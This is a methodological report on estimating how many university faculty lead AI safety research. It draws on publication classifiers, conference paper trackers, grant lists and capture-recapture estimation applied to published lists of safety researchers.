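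ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 AI safety articles released between 2018 and 2023, about 2% of all AI research. This total includes preprints, journal articles and conference papers, but only those with an English title or abstract. ETO's definition covers explainability and bias, so the total is closest to a count under the broad definition.

ETO's figures have changed between editions. ETO now counts 11,829 articles with American authors for 2019–2024, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. In the earlier edition, the American share was 30%, or about 13,500 articles. The American count fell even though the newer period replaces 2018 with 2024, when researchers were publishing much more on safety. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* suggests why. In 2025 ETO corrected many authors' affiliations, which it warned would lower some counts,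 and removed a commercial source that had supplied about 7% of the publications. Anyone comparing the two editions could mistake these revisions for a decline in American research.

ETO also ranks organisations by number of articles, and Carnegie Mellon University is first with 646. ETO's *Documentation* for the Research Almanac explains that an article counts once for a university, however many of its authors work there. Those 646 articles could come from 20 professors with about 32 each or from 323 with two each, so the ranking is of little use for counting faculty.

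Anyone counting faculty needs the individual articles. The Merged Academic Corpus is not public, but ETO's *Documentation* for its Emerging Technology Overlay describes a free file that shows which works in OpenAlex, an open database of research, the classifier selected. Joining this file to OpenAlex's author records gives a list of everyone who has written a paper that ETO considers safety research.

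### Papers at three machine learning conferences

The 2026 tracker covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, which are among the most selective conferences in machine learning. Its compilers collected all 55,794 papers that the three had accepted since 2019, up to and including ICML 2026. A language model read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to one of four classes:

- AI safety
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
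- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

It classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. Since fairness and explainability have separate classes, this total is fairly close to the middle definition. The compilers also had the model assign each safety paper to one subfield:

| Subfield | Papers |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 |
| Alignment training | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 |
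| Red-teaming | 286 |
| Safeguards | 199 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising models on tasks that people find hard to check) | 164 |
| Eleven smaller subfields | 267 |
| **Total** | **2,328** |

If interpretability doesn't count as safety research, 1,671 papers remain. Removing adversarial robustness as well leaves 1,373, or 59% of the original total. The number of faculty would probably fall by less, because a professor who leads four papers on interpretability and three on scalable oversight can still be counted for the three on scalable oversight.

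The tracker can't provide a count under the narrow definition. Its compilers wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but found that language models judged this poorly and that even human judgements could conflict. They did score how central safety was to each paper and published the model's reasoning, so others can check individual decisions or set a stricter standard.

The paper totals also limit how many people can have led three or more of these papers. If each paper has one leader, the maximum is 2,328 / 3 = 776 people, or 457 without interpretability and adversarial robustness. These maximums include leaders at companies and people who have since left the field, so the number of current PIs who have led three or more such papers at these conferences must be lower, probably by a lot.

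The tracker's data also support the Berkeley researcher who told McAleese that lists of organisations miss many academics. Its compilers searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and confirmed a connection to at least one in about 600 papers. They think they missed around 10% of affiliations, but that would still leave more than 1,500 papers whose authors a search of safety organisations would probably not find.

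### Why the two totals differ

ETO's 45,000 articles and the tracker's 2,328 papers cover mostly different years. Only 215 of the tracker's safety papers appeared before 2024, when ETO's period ends. ETO's total also includes journals, preprints and hundreds of smaller conferences, and its definition includes subjects that the tracker puts in other classes.

The percentages are even easier to misread because they have different denominators. The tracker classes 4.2% of papers as safety, while ETO finds about 2%, even though the tracker's definition is narrower. ETO divides by all AI research, which includes many articles applying AI to medicine, engineering and other subjects. The tracker divides by papers at three selective conferences, mostly from the past few years.

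For a fair comparison, someone could use the free file to look up ETO's classification of every paper the three conferences accepted from 2019 to 2023, then compare it with the tracker's classification of the same paper. This would show how much of the difference comes from the definitions and the classifiers. It would probably take a few days, since both projects publish their decisions paper by paper.

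### When most of the selected papers are wrong

A classifier can be right about nearly every paper and still produce a poor list of safety papers, because safety papers are rare. Suppose a collection contains 10,000 AI papers, of which 200 are about safety. A classifier finds 90% of those and wrongly selects 2% of the others:

| | Selected | Not selected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 180 | 20 | 200 |
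| Other papers | 196 | 9,604 | 9,800 |
| **Total** | **376** | **9,624** | **10,000** |

The classifier labels 97.8% of the papers correctly, but 196 of the 376 it selects are not about safety, so its precision is only 48%. If half the papers in the collection had been about safety, the same classifier would have had a precision of about 98%. Precision measured on a sample with many safety papers therefore doesn't apply to AI research as a whole.

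This affects how much weight to put on ETO's 73.1%. ETO's reported precision, recall and F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) imply that about three in ten of its test articles were about safety, and that the model wrongly selected about 13% of the rest. It can't have made mistakes at that rate across all AI research, because it selected only about 2% of all articles. The test articles were probably harder to classify than average, since ETO took some of them from conferences and workshops relevant to safety. But even a 1% false-positive rate across all AI research would mean that about half of the 45,000 articles the model selected weren't about safety.

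ETO acknowledges that its model sometimes produces false positives and describes its figures as estimates. Checking 200 randomly chosen articles from the 45,000 by hand would give the precision to within about seven percentage points. A compiler could then correct the total:

*corrected total = number selected × precision / recall*

In the invented collection, this gives 376 × 0.479 / 0.9 ≈ 200, which is the correct total. With ETO's recall of 79.8%, the corrected total would be about 41,000 if the published precision held for all AI research and about 28,000 if precision were 50%.

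The correction doesn't identify which papers were wrongly selected, though, and counting faculty requires that information. If 1,000 professors had each led 40 papers, none of them on safety, and the false-positive rate were 2%, counting everyone with at least one selected paper would wrongly include about 554 of them. Requiring at least three selected papers would reduce that number to about 46.

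That calculation assumes that the errors are independent, and often they aren't. If the classifier misreads "alignment" in the work of a professor who lines up medical scans, it may select most of her papers. No threshold will then exclude her, but anyone who glances at her web page will see the mistake. Checking 45,000 articles by hand would take years, whereas a compiler can check a few hundred people in a couple of weeks, so manual checking is best left until the classifier has produced a list of names.

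### Matching papers to people

Databases can merge researchers who share a name into one record, or split one researcher's papers among several records because she has published under different versions of her name. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found an extreme case of merging in OpenAlex, where an author named Xiaohong Chen had 19,030 publications.

Merging two people's records or splitting one person's can change a faculty count. Suppose a professor has led 10 papers, 5 of them on safety, and a database merges her with a namesake who has led 40 papers on something else. Her safety share falls from 50% to 10%, so she is left out if the cut-off is 20%. Splitting can raise the count. If a professor has led 20 papers, 6 of them on safety, and the database divides them into one record with 4 safety papers out of 12 and another with 2 out of 8, both records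 pass the cut-off and he is counted twice.

The problem is worst for Chinese names, which are common in machine learning. Names written with different Chinese characters often look the same in Pinyin, the standard system for writing Chinese in the Latin alphabet. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (2026) tested a method for telling authors apart on names in both forms. The method never merged two people when it used characters, but its precision fell to 95.3% with Pinyin. Recall was about 81% in both cases, which suggests that splitting one person into several was the more common mistake.

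Email addresses, affiliations and online profiles can help distinguish authors who share a name. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) used all three for researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS between 2003 and 2012. In a manual check of 100 authors, every paper listed was certainly the author's own for 96 of them. The check didn't look for missing papers, so it could detect only cases where different people had been merged. According to the study, fewer Chinese researchers published at these conferences then, so the procedure might do worse today.

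Computer scientists are often easier to look up in DBLP, a free bibliography of their field that adds a number to names shared by several people. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) took its author and venue data from DBLP and the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing. DBLP isn't much help with philosophers or lawyers, but there are few enough of them in safety research to look up individually.

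### Who led the work

After identifying a paper's authors, a compiler has to decide which of them led it. *Every Author as First Author* (2023) explains that crediting the last author, the rule suggested earlier for machine learning, also suits many natural sciences, but that economists, mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists list authors alphabetically by default. In those subjects, the rule would hardly ever credit a professor called Abbott with leading her own research, and might credit a doctoral student called Zhou instead.

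Some author lists are in alphabetical order by accident, so counting every alphabetical list overstates how often the order is deliberate. With M authors, the chance of an accidental match is 1/M!, which is 50% for two authors and less than 1% for five. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) found that about 15% to 22% of papers were in alphabetical order, depending on the discipline. It shuffled the names at random to estimate how many lists would be alphabetical by accident, and concluded that only 1.58% were deliberate.

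Alphabetical author order is a bigger problem in computer science, because the last author may not be the one who leads the project. *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (2016) found that alphabetical order was both widespread and significantly more common than chance would explain in 630 of the subject's 5,622 conferences and journals, which had published 15.4% of the papers with more than one author. The main machine learning conferences don't generally follow this convention, so the last-author rule should work for most safety faculty. The exceptions will mostly be people who approach alignment through mathematics, game theory or theoretical computer science. If most of a professor's papers with three or more authors are in alphabetical order, the compiler should ignore the order and check her group's web page to see which projects she leads.

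The rule also misses a professor when two run a project together, because only one of them can be last. A company researcher may take the last place on a paper that a student wrote during an internship, even though the student's professor shaped the work. Decisions about who led a paper can change a count substantially. In the conference tracker, Google DeepMind researchers are authors on 107 safety papers, but the compilers judged that DeepMind led only 42. They were deliberately more lenient with non-corporate organisations, crediting Mila with some papers that its members had only co-authored or mentored. A faculty count needs to apply the same standard to companies and non-corporate organisations.

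### Finding which leaders are faculty

Affiliations can help show whether an author works at a university or a company. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) used language models to label the authors' institutions on each paper as academic, industry, mixed or unknown, and used email addresses when the first attempt found no clear institution. The results needed checking. For example, the model listed "Computer Science Engineering" as a second academic institution for a paper by authors at Arizona State University and IBM Research. Even a correct label doesn't distinguish professors from their students, and it can be out of date because it records where the author worked when the paper came out.

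A faculty register solves most of this. CSRankings' *Faculty Submission* page requires each professor's name exactly as it appears in DBLP, including any number that distinguishes them from others with the same name. Someone compiling a count can therefore match the last authors of safety papers to the register automatically. CSRankings' *Computer Science Rankings* page used DBLP data from July 2026, so its publication records are recent. Its faculty list is only as current as the latest submissions, because volunteers propose additions and changes for a maintainer to review.

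The register's publication scores are less useful. CSRankings divides each paper's credit equally among its authors, so a professor who leads a ten-author paper gets 0.1, the same as each coauthor. This stops departments from inflating their rankings by adding names, but it makes the scores a poor measure of how much research someone leads.

Temple University's *Scholar Ranking* (2023) is an alternative for the United States. It covers tenure-track computer scientists in 185 doctoral programmes and estimates that its raw data are about 95% correct. The data were collected in autumn 2021, so anyone hired since then is missing. It would be more useful for reconstructing an earlier count than for a current one.

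Both registers omit some people who should count, including research professors and most philosophers and lawyers, so a compiler should look up anyone who doesn't match a register entry before removing them. Suppose 400 people have led enough safety papers to qualify, and 220 of them are in the register. Of the other 180, perhaps 110 work at companies, 30 are students or postdocs, and 40 hold faculty posts that the register excludes. Counting only the people in the register would give 220 faculty instead of 260, and the missing 40 would include nearly everyone outside computer science.

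### Setting the threshold

The share-of-papers formula given earlier uses a percentage, but many compilers would find it more natural to require a minimum number of safety papers. The choice matters because groups differ so much in size. A professor with 25 students and postdocs might put her name last on 60 papers in three years, while a new assistant professor with two students might lead four. Here are four invented PIs:

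| PI | Papers led in three years | On safety | Share | At least 3 papers | At least 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large general machine learning group | 60 | 6 | 10% | In | Out |
| Large safety group | 30 | 20 | 67% | In | In |
| Small group, half on safety | 4 | 2 | 50% | Out | In |
| Small group with one safety project | 5 | 1 | 20% | Out | In |

Requiring three safety papers favours large groups. A general machine learning professor can qualify with a tenth of her research on safety, while an assistant professor who spends half of his on it can miss the threshold because he publishes less. Requiring safety papers to make up 20% of a PI's output favours small groups, since a PI with few publications can qualify with a single paper, which the classifier may have selected by mistake.

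A sensible compromise is to require both a 20% share and at least two safety papers. This would include the large safety group and the small group that is half on safety. A doctoral applicant would probably also want the large general group, since six safety papers in three years suggest that several of its students work on the subject. A list for applicants could therefore also include anyone with five or more safety papers, whatever their share.

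The compiler should calculate the share of safety papers from all the papers a PI has led. Suppose a PI leads 20 papers in three years, 4 at the big machine learning conferences and 16 at robotics conferences. If 2 of the 4 are about safety and none of the 16 are, her share is 50% in the tracker's collection but only 10% overall.

### Work that conferences miss

Many safety researchers rarely publish at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS. Someone who studies jailbreaks may prefer security conferences, and someone who studies how people supervise AI systems may publish at human–computer interaction conferences. CSRankings covers leading conferences in both fields, so they are easy to add to a collection. Lawyers, philosophers and political scientists mostly write journal articles and books. The tracker found only 26 papers on policy and governance in eight years, mainly because these researchers publish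 elsewhere.

Some technical subjects are almost absent too. The tracker has nine papers on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to undermine its operators. It has five on model organisms, which are models trained to have a dangerous flaw so that researchers can study it. Researchers in these areas often publish preprints, reports and blog posts instead of peer-reviewed papers, and the tracker's compilers consider this an important limitation of their data. Juric and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2020 and added that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had decided not to publish most of its work for security reasons. The omission should affect a faculty count less than a count of the whole field, because universities reward peer-reviewed publications and most professors eventually produce some.

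Language is a more serious problem for counts by country. The classifier skips articles without an English title or abstract, and ETO has lost access to many Chinese journals it used to cover. Chinese machine learning professors usually publish in English, so the counts probably miss few of them, but they could easily miss professors who write about AI governance for a Chinese audience.

New safety faculty are hard to find in any collection of publications. A professor who turned to safety last year may have hired students and won a grant but not yet published any safety papers. ETO also warns that its data for the most recent two years may be materially incomplete, so a three-year window could contain only one year of reasonably full data.

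## Counting from grant lists

Grant lists can reveal some of the new safety faculty whom publication records miss, because professors win grants before they publish the results. Funders also usually record who is responsible for a project, so the person counting doesn't have to guess from the order of authors. But funders keep these records to account for money, and their lists omit the many professors who do safety research without a grant from a safety programme.

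### Turning awards into people

The compiler should list every university investigator on a programme's awards, because counting only project leaders misses many PIs. NSF funded 11 projects in the first round of its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) programme and named one to three universities for each. The total is 18 if a university is counted once for each of its projects. If each university had at least one investigator on each of its projects, the round supported at least 18 people.

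University news pages add a few more. Tucker, writing for the University of Illinois, names two Illinois professors on one project. Penn ASSET, a University of Pennsylvania centre for trustworthy AI, reports that Dinesh Jayaraman had three co-investigators in one Penn department. These additions raise the minimum to 22, twice the number of projects.

Compilers should remove duplicates by matching people rather than project titles. When several universities share an NSF project, each can have its own award number and lead investigator. CPS-VO, a website for researchers who study machines controlled by software, lists one privacy project twice, once under Zhaojian Li and once under Yongqiang Wang. Deleting the second record as a duplicate would leave out a lead investigator. One person can also have more than one award. Stanford's Department of Management Science and Engineering reports that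 Ben Van Roy has two from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, one for his own project and one shared with John Duchi and Ramesh Johari. Adding up the names on both awards would give four people instead of three.

Award lists often omit job titles. The UK AI Security Institute names three people without ranks for a University of Leeds project in a separate programme on systemic safety, so a compiler has to look up which of them lead groups. Participant lists from funders' events need even more checking. For example, *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) lists NSF staff and employees of IBM Research and the software company Galois among the participants.

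Finally, each person's award dates need checking against the date of the count. Tianyi Zhang's SLES award at Purdue runs from October 2024 to September 2027, so it covers a count taken in November 2026. A three-year award that began in October 2023 would have ended by then, but its holder may still work on safety. It therefore makes sense to keep anyone whose award was active at some point in the three years used for publications, and then read their recent papers.

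### The main programmes in 2026

**Coefficient Giving**, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put its spending on technical alignment and oversight at around $12 million in 2024. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is its main funder. The $12 million covers companies, charities and universities, so it doesn't show how many professors were funded. Open Philanthropy made these grants under the heading of potential risks from advanced AI, which is close to the narrow definition. But it also helped pay for SLES, most of whose projects belong only in a broad count, so a funder's motive can't determine how to classify the people it funds.

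**The Future of Life Institute** funds research projects and fellowships. Its first round of project grants, in 2015, gave about $7 million to 37 projects, but those awards are too old to show who works on safety now. The fellowships are more recent, but they go to doctoral students and postdocs, so anyone counting faculty has to find each fellow's supervisor. The institute defines existential safety research by its likely usefulness, which is the hardest test for a coder to apply.

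**Schmidt Sciences**, the nonprofit founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, started the AI Safety Science programme, later renamed Science of Trustworthy AI. Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced 27 projects on testing and evaluating language models to make them less likely to cause harm, make errors or be misused. The scope of these projects roughly matches the middle definition.

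The 2026 call, which closed in May, focused more on advanced systems. Schmidt Sciences asked for research on why training produces models with the wrong goals, how to measure and correct this, and how to oversee systems with superhuman abilities. It offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1–5 million or more in another. For the larger grants, it gave priority to projects that were demonstrably a main focus for the lead investigator. A larger grant is therefore better evidence that a professor would pass a 50% cut-off.

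**NSF's SLES programme** is closed and archived. Its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), budgeted $20 million over two years for about nine awards a year. It defined safety to include robustness, reliability under uncertainty and resilience to extreme events. It excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, so a proposal on jailbreaks would not have qualified, although jailbreaks are central to the middle definition.

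The projects reflect that choice. Most of the first 11 concern robots, vehicles, power systems or general methods for autonomous systems. Judging by NSF's summaries, only two are clearly about generative AI, one at Harvard and one shared by UCLA and Illinois. Someone compiling a count can find the investigators by searching NSF's award records for titles containing "SLES:", which NSF told applicants to use.

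**The Alignment Project** began in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reported more than 800 applications from 42 countries, of which 101 were shortlisted and 60 received grants. New partners had by then raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The announcement promised another round in summer 2026, but the institute's website for the programme, *The Alignment Project*, now says that applications are closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

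The UK AI Security Institute defines alignment as developing AI systems that "operate according to our goals, without unintended or harmful behaviours". It also wants them to remain under human oversight and control. That aim is close to the narrow definition, but the funded projects come from subjects as varied as mathematics, economics and cognitive science. The institute's announcement describes three of the 60 projects. Two are led by university professors, and the third is at LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio. These three were chosen to show variety, so they can't be used to estimate what share of the 60 are university-led.

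The three programmes with the clearest figures compare as follows:

| Programme | Awards | Money | University recipients | Closest definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt Sciences, first round | 27 projects | $10 million | 47 to 52 of 58 people on its current list | Middle |
| SLES, first round | 11 projects | $10.9 million | All 11 projects | Broad |
| Alignment Project, first round | 60 projects | £27 million | At least 2 of the 60 projects | Narrow |

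The university figures for Schmidt Sciences come from the following count.

### A hand count of Schmidt Sciences' awardees

Schmidt Sciences' *Awardees* puts the recipients of all its programmes in one alphabetical list, with astronomers and climate scientists among the AI researchers. From Maksym Andriushchenko to Susu Zhang, 59 entries carry the label "Science of Trustworthy AI". The list gives neither employers nor ranks, so the count below relies on looking up where people work:

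| Step | Entries removed or set aside | Left |
|---|---|---|
| All entries with the label | None | 59 |
| Remove repeats | Kellin Pelrine's second entry | 58 |
| Remove nonprofit staff | Chris Cundy and Kellin Pelrine (FAR.AI), Owain Evans (Truthful AI), Evan Miyazono and Daniel Windham (Atlas Computing), Neev Parikh (METR) | 52 |
| Set aside institute group leaders | Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping (ELLIS Institute Tübingen) | 50 |
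| Set aside people whose post needs checking | Thilo Hagendorff, Anna Leshinskaya, Chan Young Park | 47 |

The list therefore contains 47 professors, or up to 52 if all five people set aside qualify. The two Tübingen researchers lead groups at an institute, so under the earlier rule they count once a university has given them an appointment or the right to supervise. Hagendorff leads a research group at the University of Stuttgart, and whether he qualifies depends on whether he supervises doctoral students himself. A compiler would first need to establish whether Leshinskaya and Park hold faculty posts.

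These 47 people are candidates for a safety count, but some of them would not qualify. For example, Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington has published widely on bias in AI. According to the Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026), she received $300,000 to study when and why language models reason towards a favoured conclusion. The project aims to make their reasoning fairer as well as safer. The project probably fits the middle definition, but it may be less than 20% of her research, and the rest might count only under the broad definition.

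The list also leaves out Zico Kolter, whom Schmidt Sciences named among the first recipients in February 2025 and later called a grantee when it joined the Alignment Project. Pang Wei Koh, a professor at the University of Washington, has an entry with no programme listed. Adding Kolter would bring the count to 48, and adding Koh might bring it to 49.

Other safety professors appear under different programmes. Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Roger Grosse are fellows of AI2050, a programme about making AI benefit society. Counting every AI2050 fellow would include these three, but also the artist Stephanie Dinkins and the drug researcher Kelly Chibale. The programme's aims are much wider than safety, and the 28 fellowships that Schmidt Sciences (2025) announced in November 2025 also cover building AI scientists and improving medical research. Mor Geva, who studies the internals of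 language models at Tel Aviv University, is on the list only because she once won a postdoctoral award. Finding such people requires reading every name, including those in programmes that have nothing to do with AI.

### Errors peculiar to grants

Some award announcements don't name a PI. NSF's announcement of the first SLES awards, for example, lists universities and project titles, so a compiler also has to search the award records to find the investigators. A gift to a university centre is harder to trace, because the money might support ten professors, one professor's students or an administrator. A compiler can't count anyone from such a gift without a budget or staff list.

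Funders also give money to other funders. Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million for SLES, equal to a quarter of the programme's planned budget. Someone using only Open Philanthropy's records would find one grant to a government agency and no professors, and adding those records to NSF's grant list would count the money twice.

Pooled funds put more organisations between donor and recipient. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund supported by four AI companies and several philanthropists. The forum took over management of the fund from an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, after the institute announced in 2025 that it was closing. Someone compiling a list of the fund's recipients may have to search under both managers.

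The same award can also appear under two funders. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, is funding four Canadian projects in the Alignment Project. If the British programme's 60 projects already include these four, adding the two counts would give 64 instead of 60. One person can also hold separate awards from two funders. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* names Andriushchenko, Geiping and Sahar Abdelnabi as recipients of an Alignment Project grant, and the first two are also on Schmidt Sciences' list. Matching the lists by name avoids counting them twice.

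A more difficult problem is that some recipients will leave the subject when the money runs out. The Alignment Project funds the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT to apply the economics of incentives and information to controlling AI. They may continue afterwards or return to other questions. Since the institute doesn't expect to repeat the programme in 2026, newcomers it funded may have to find money elsewhere to stay in the field. A reasonable rule is to count recipients while the award is active, if the funded work makes up enough of their research, and to require a new award or qualifying publications after that.

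Applicants also adapt their wording to the call for proposals. NSF required every SLES proposal to include a section called "Safety Plan" and returned those without one unread, so every funded project has a safety plan, even if its investigators had never used the phrase before. NSF did try to exclude superficial cases by rejecting proposals that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better performance. Anyone compiling a count can check for relabelling by comparing the funded project with the professor's papers from before the call. If the methods and problems are the same and only the introduction has changed, the grant is weak evidence that the professor has moved into safety.

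The largest group that grant lists miss is probably faculty who pay for safety research from general funds. A professor may support students through teaching posts, a general computer science grant or money the university gave her when it hired her. Philosophers and lawyers may need little funding beyond their salaries. The lists also miss faculty who apply to safety programmes and are rejected. The Alignment Project turned down more than 740 applications, and some must have come from professors who already worked on alignment. Other faculty are not eligible to apply. SLES, for example, was open only to organisations in the United States.

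### Testing coverage with acknowledgements

Acknowledgements in conference papers usually name funders, so they can show how much safety research the grant lists would miss. The conference tracker's compilers checked acknowledgements and authors' affiliations for links to safety organisations, training programmes and funders.

In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had at least one of these connections. That share is unreliable because one paper changes it by 11 percentage points. In 2026, the compilers could retrieve the text of 954 papers. They found at least one connection in 150 of them, or about 16%, and found none in the other 804.

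Even the 16% figure overestimates the share of papers that came from safety grants, because it includes papers by people employed at safety organisations. Across all years, the compilers found Open Philanthropy credited in 120 papers, about 5% of the roughly 2,300 they searched. The next two philanthropic funders were the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants to individuals, with 10 papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with 8. Together, the three were credited in at most 6% of the papers.

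Coverage of people could be better than coverage of papers, since one acknowledgement is enough to find a professor. Suppose a PI leads three safety papers and each has a 16% chance of a detected connection. If the chances are independent, the probability of finding at least one is 1 − 0.84³, or about 41%. They are unlikely to be, because a grant often supports several papers from one group while another group has none, so the true figure is probably between 16% and 41%. Some of those connections would also come through a student's fellowship or a coauthor's employer, in which case the PI's own name would not be on any grant list.

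A count based only on safety funders' lists would therefore probably miss most of the faculty who lead safety research under the middle definition. It would also tend to understate growth. Between 2019 and 2026, the number of papers with a detected connection grew 30-fold, while the number of all safety papers searched grew 106-fold. Safety funders' lists are useful for finding names and seeing when someone entered the field, but a professor's absence from them is weak evidence about what she studies.

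The tracker's figures are a lower bound because the search could find only the organisations its compilers had selected. It covered only the affiliations on the first page and the first part of the acknowledgements, so it could miss a funder or mentor thanked deep in an appendix. Authors may also name only the last funder in a chain. For example, a professor with an SLES award might thank NSF but not Open Philanthropy, which helped fund the research. The compilers estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations. Even if they had missed half the connections in 2026, 654 of the 954 papers (69%) would still have none.

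## Combining the sources and estimating who is missing

Member lists, publications and awards each omit some faculty who appear in another of these sources, so a compiler should merge all three. The compiler can also use the overlap between the sources to estimate roughly how many people are missing from all of them.

A published census would save this work, but fourteen searches of the web, news sites and preprints found none from 2025 or 2026. The searches may have missed one. The closest match is a new report that covers only China. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, announced it in July 2026 in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), the report names 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. If each university group has at least one PI, China has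 at least 20 PIs, and more if some groups have several.

*AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes a broader project, in which the training programme MATS paid a contractor to find every organisation working on AI safety and establish or estimate its headcount and spending. The contractor worked on this for several weeks in spring 2026 and expected MATS to publish a formal report later that year. That report would count organisations' staff, not faculty. Much larger collections of names exist, such as the 20,690 authors in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, but these include people of any rank, and about half the papers they wrote are purely about ethics.

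### Merging the lists

Matching identical names can miss people who appear on more than one list. It finds 15 people on both the Future of Life Institute's faculty list and the 80,000 Hours table of possible supervisors, but the correct number is 19. It misses Jacob Steinhardt because only one list gives his middle name, Jaime Fernández Fisac because only one list prints the accent, Philip Torr because one list spells his first name with a double "l", and another Oxford professor because the lists give different first names. Matching on surname and university finds all four, once the compiler has removed accents and made "UC Berkeley" the same as "University of California, Berkeley".

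But matching people by university is also unreliable, because people move and hold several posts. *What holds AI safety together?*, a study of co-authorship in 200 AI safety papers, found that a small group of researchers with multiple affiliations holds the network together, and that they often switch between academia and industry in mid-career. AI Watch lists one alignment researcher, Paul Christiano, under ten organisations. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* names Zico Kolter in its entry on OpenAI, although he is a professor at Carnegie Mellon. A program that required both name and organisation to match would count him as two people, and a compiler who then deleted company staff might lose track of him.

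It is safer to match on a permanent identifier, such as a DBLP page, and settle the remaining pairs by hand. Each person then gets one row, which records the post they hold on the date of the count and, for every source that lists them, the post it gives and the date the compiler copied it. Without a record of the sources, the compiler cannot calculate their overlap later.

Some of the names will be wrong. A commenter under *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* looked at five people listed on a Leverhulme Centre page. One was already in the count under another Cambridge centre, and a second didn't seem to focus on safety.

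The two lists have only 103 different people between them, so a compiler can check them all. Longer lists need a random sample. Suppose a compiler has 1,000 names, checks 100 at random and finds that 12 don't qualify. The best estimate is that 880 do, with a 95% interval of about 816 to 944. A sample of the people the rules rejected is also worth checking. If the rules rejected 5,000 people and 2 out of 100 in the sample should have stayed, about 100 faculty are missing from the list. That estimate is much less certain, with an interval of roughly 12 to 350, because it depends on two people.

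Finally, the compiler should publish what they excluded and why. Silva collected 69,344 papers and dropped 54 that had no usable abstract, so readers can see that the exclusions barely matter. A faculty count will exclude a much larger share, so it should give the number removed for each reason, such as "left for a company" or "too few safety papers". Publishing names is reasonable when the reason is public record, as with Peter Clark, who works at a nonprofit. It's less fair to name professors whose research one coder judged not sufficiently about safety.

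### Estimating the missing from the overlap

Capture-recapture estimates the size of a population from the overlap between two incomplete lists of it. Ecologists use it to count the fish in a lake. They catch 100, mark them and put them back. A week later they catch 50 and find that 10 are marked. This suggests that the 100 marked fish are probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake, so the lake holds about 500.

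With lists of people, appearing on the first list is the mark. If n₁ people are on the first list, n₂ on the second and m on both, the share of the second list that is marked should be close to the share of the whole population N that is marked:

*m / n₂ ≈ n₁ / N, so N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m*

As an illustration, the following calculation applies this method to the two public lists, the 80,000 Hours table from November 2025 and the Future of Life Institute's list from November 2026. Neither organisation has published such an estimate.

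| | In the 80,000 Hours table | Not in it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the Future of Life Institute's list | 19 | 45 | 64 |
| Not on it | 39 | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Total** | **58** | **Unknown** | **Unknown** |

The simple formula gives (64 × 58) / 19 ≈ 195. It tends to overestimate when the overlap is small, and it fails completely when the overlap is zero. Chapman's version corrects for this by adding one to each number and subtracting one at the end:

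*N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = (65 × 59) / 20 − 1 ≈ 190*

So about 190 people belong to the population that the lists draw on, of whom 103 are on at least one list and nearly 90 are on neither. The usual formula for the variance is:

*Var(N) = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / [(m + 1)²(m + 2)] = (65 × 59 × 45 × 39) / (20² × 21) ≈ 801*

The standard error is the square root of this, about 28. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a rough 95% interval of 135 to 246. An interval calculated on a logarithmic scale extends further above the estimate than below it, from about 150 to 266.

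### Testing the assumptions

The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more or less likely to be on the other. This is doubtful. The Future of Life Institute presents its list as a place to find a faculty mentor, so anyone compiling a table of supervisors might well have looked there. Compilers in this field often reuse each other's work; Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, for example, took individual safety researchers from an earlier survey. Sharing names increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

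The two lists alone can't show how much this matters, but it is possible to work out how strong the dependence would have to be. Of the 64 people on the institute's list, 19 (30%) are also in the 80,000 Hours table. The table below shows what share of everyone else would be in it for different true totals:

| True total | Expected overlap if the lists were independent | Share of non-members in the 80,000 Hours table |
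|---|---|---|
| 150 | 24.7 | 45% |
| 191 | 19.4 | 31% |
| 300 | 12.4 | 17% |
| 500 | 7.4 | 9% |

If the true total were 500, members would therefore have to be about three times as likely as non-members to appear in the table. That seems quite possible, because members have said publicly that they care about the subject, and students looking for a supervisor would want to know that.

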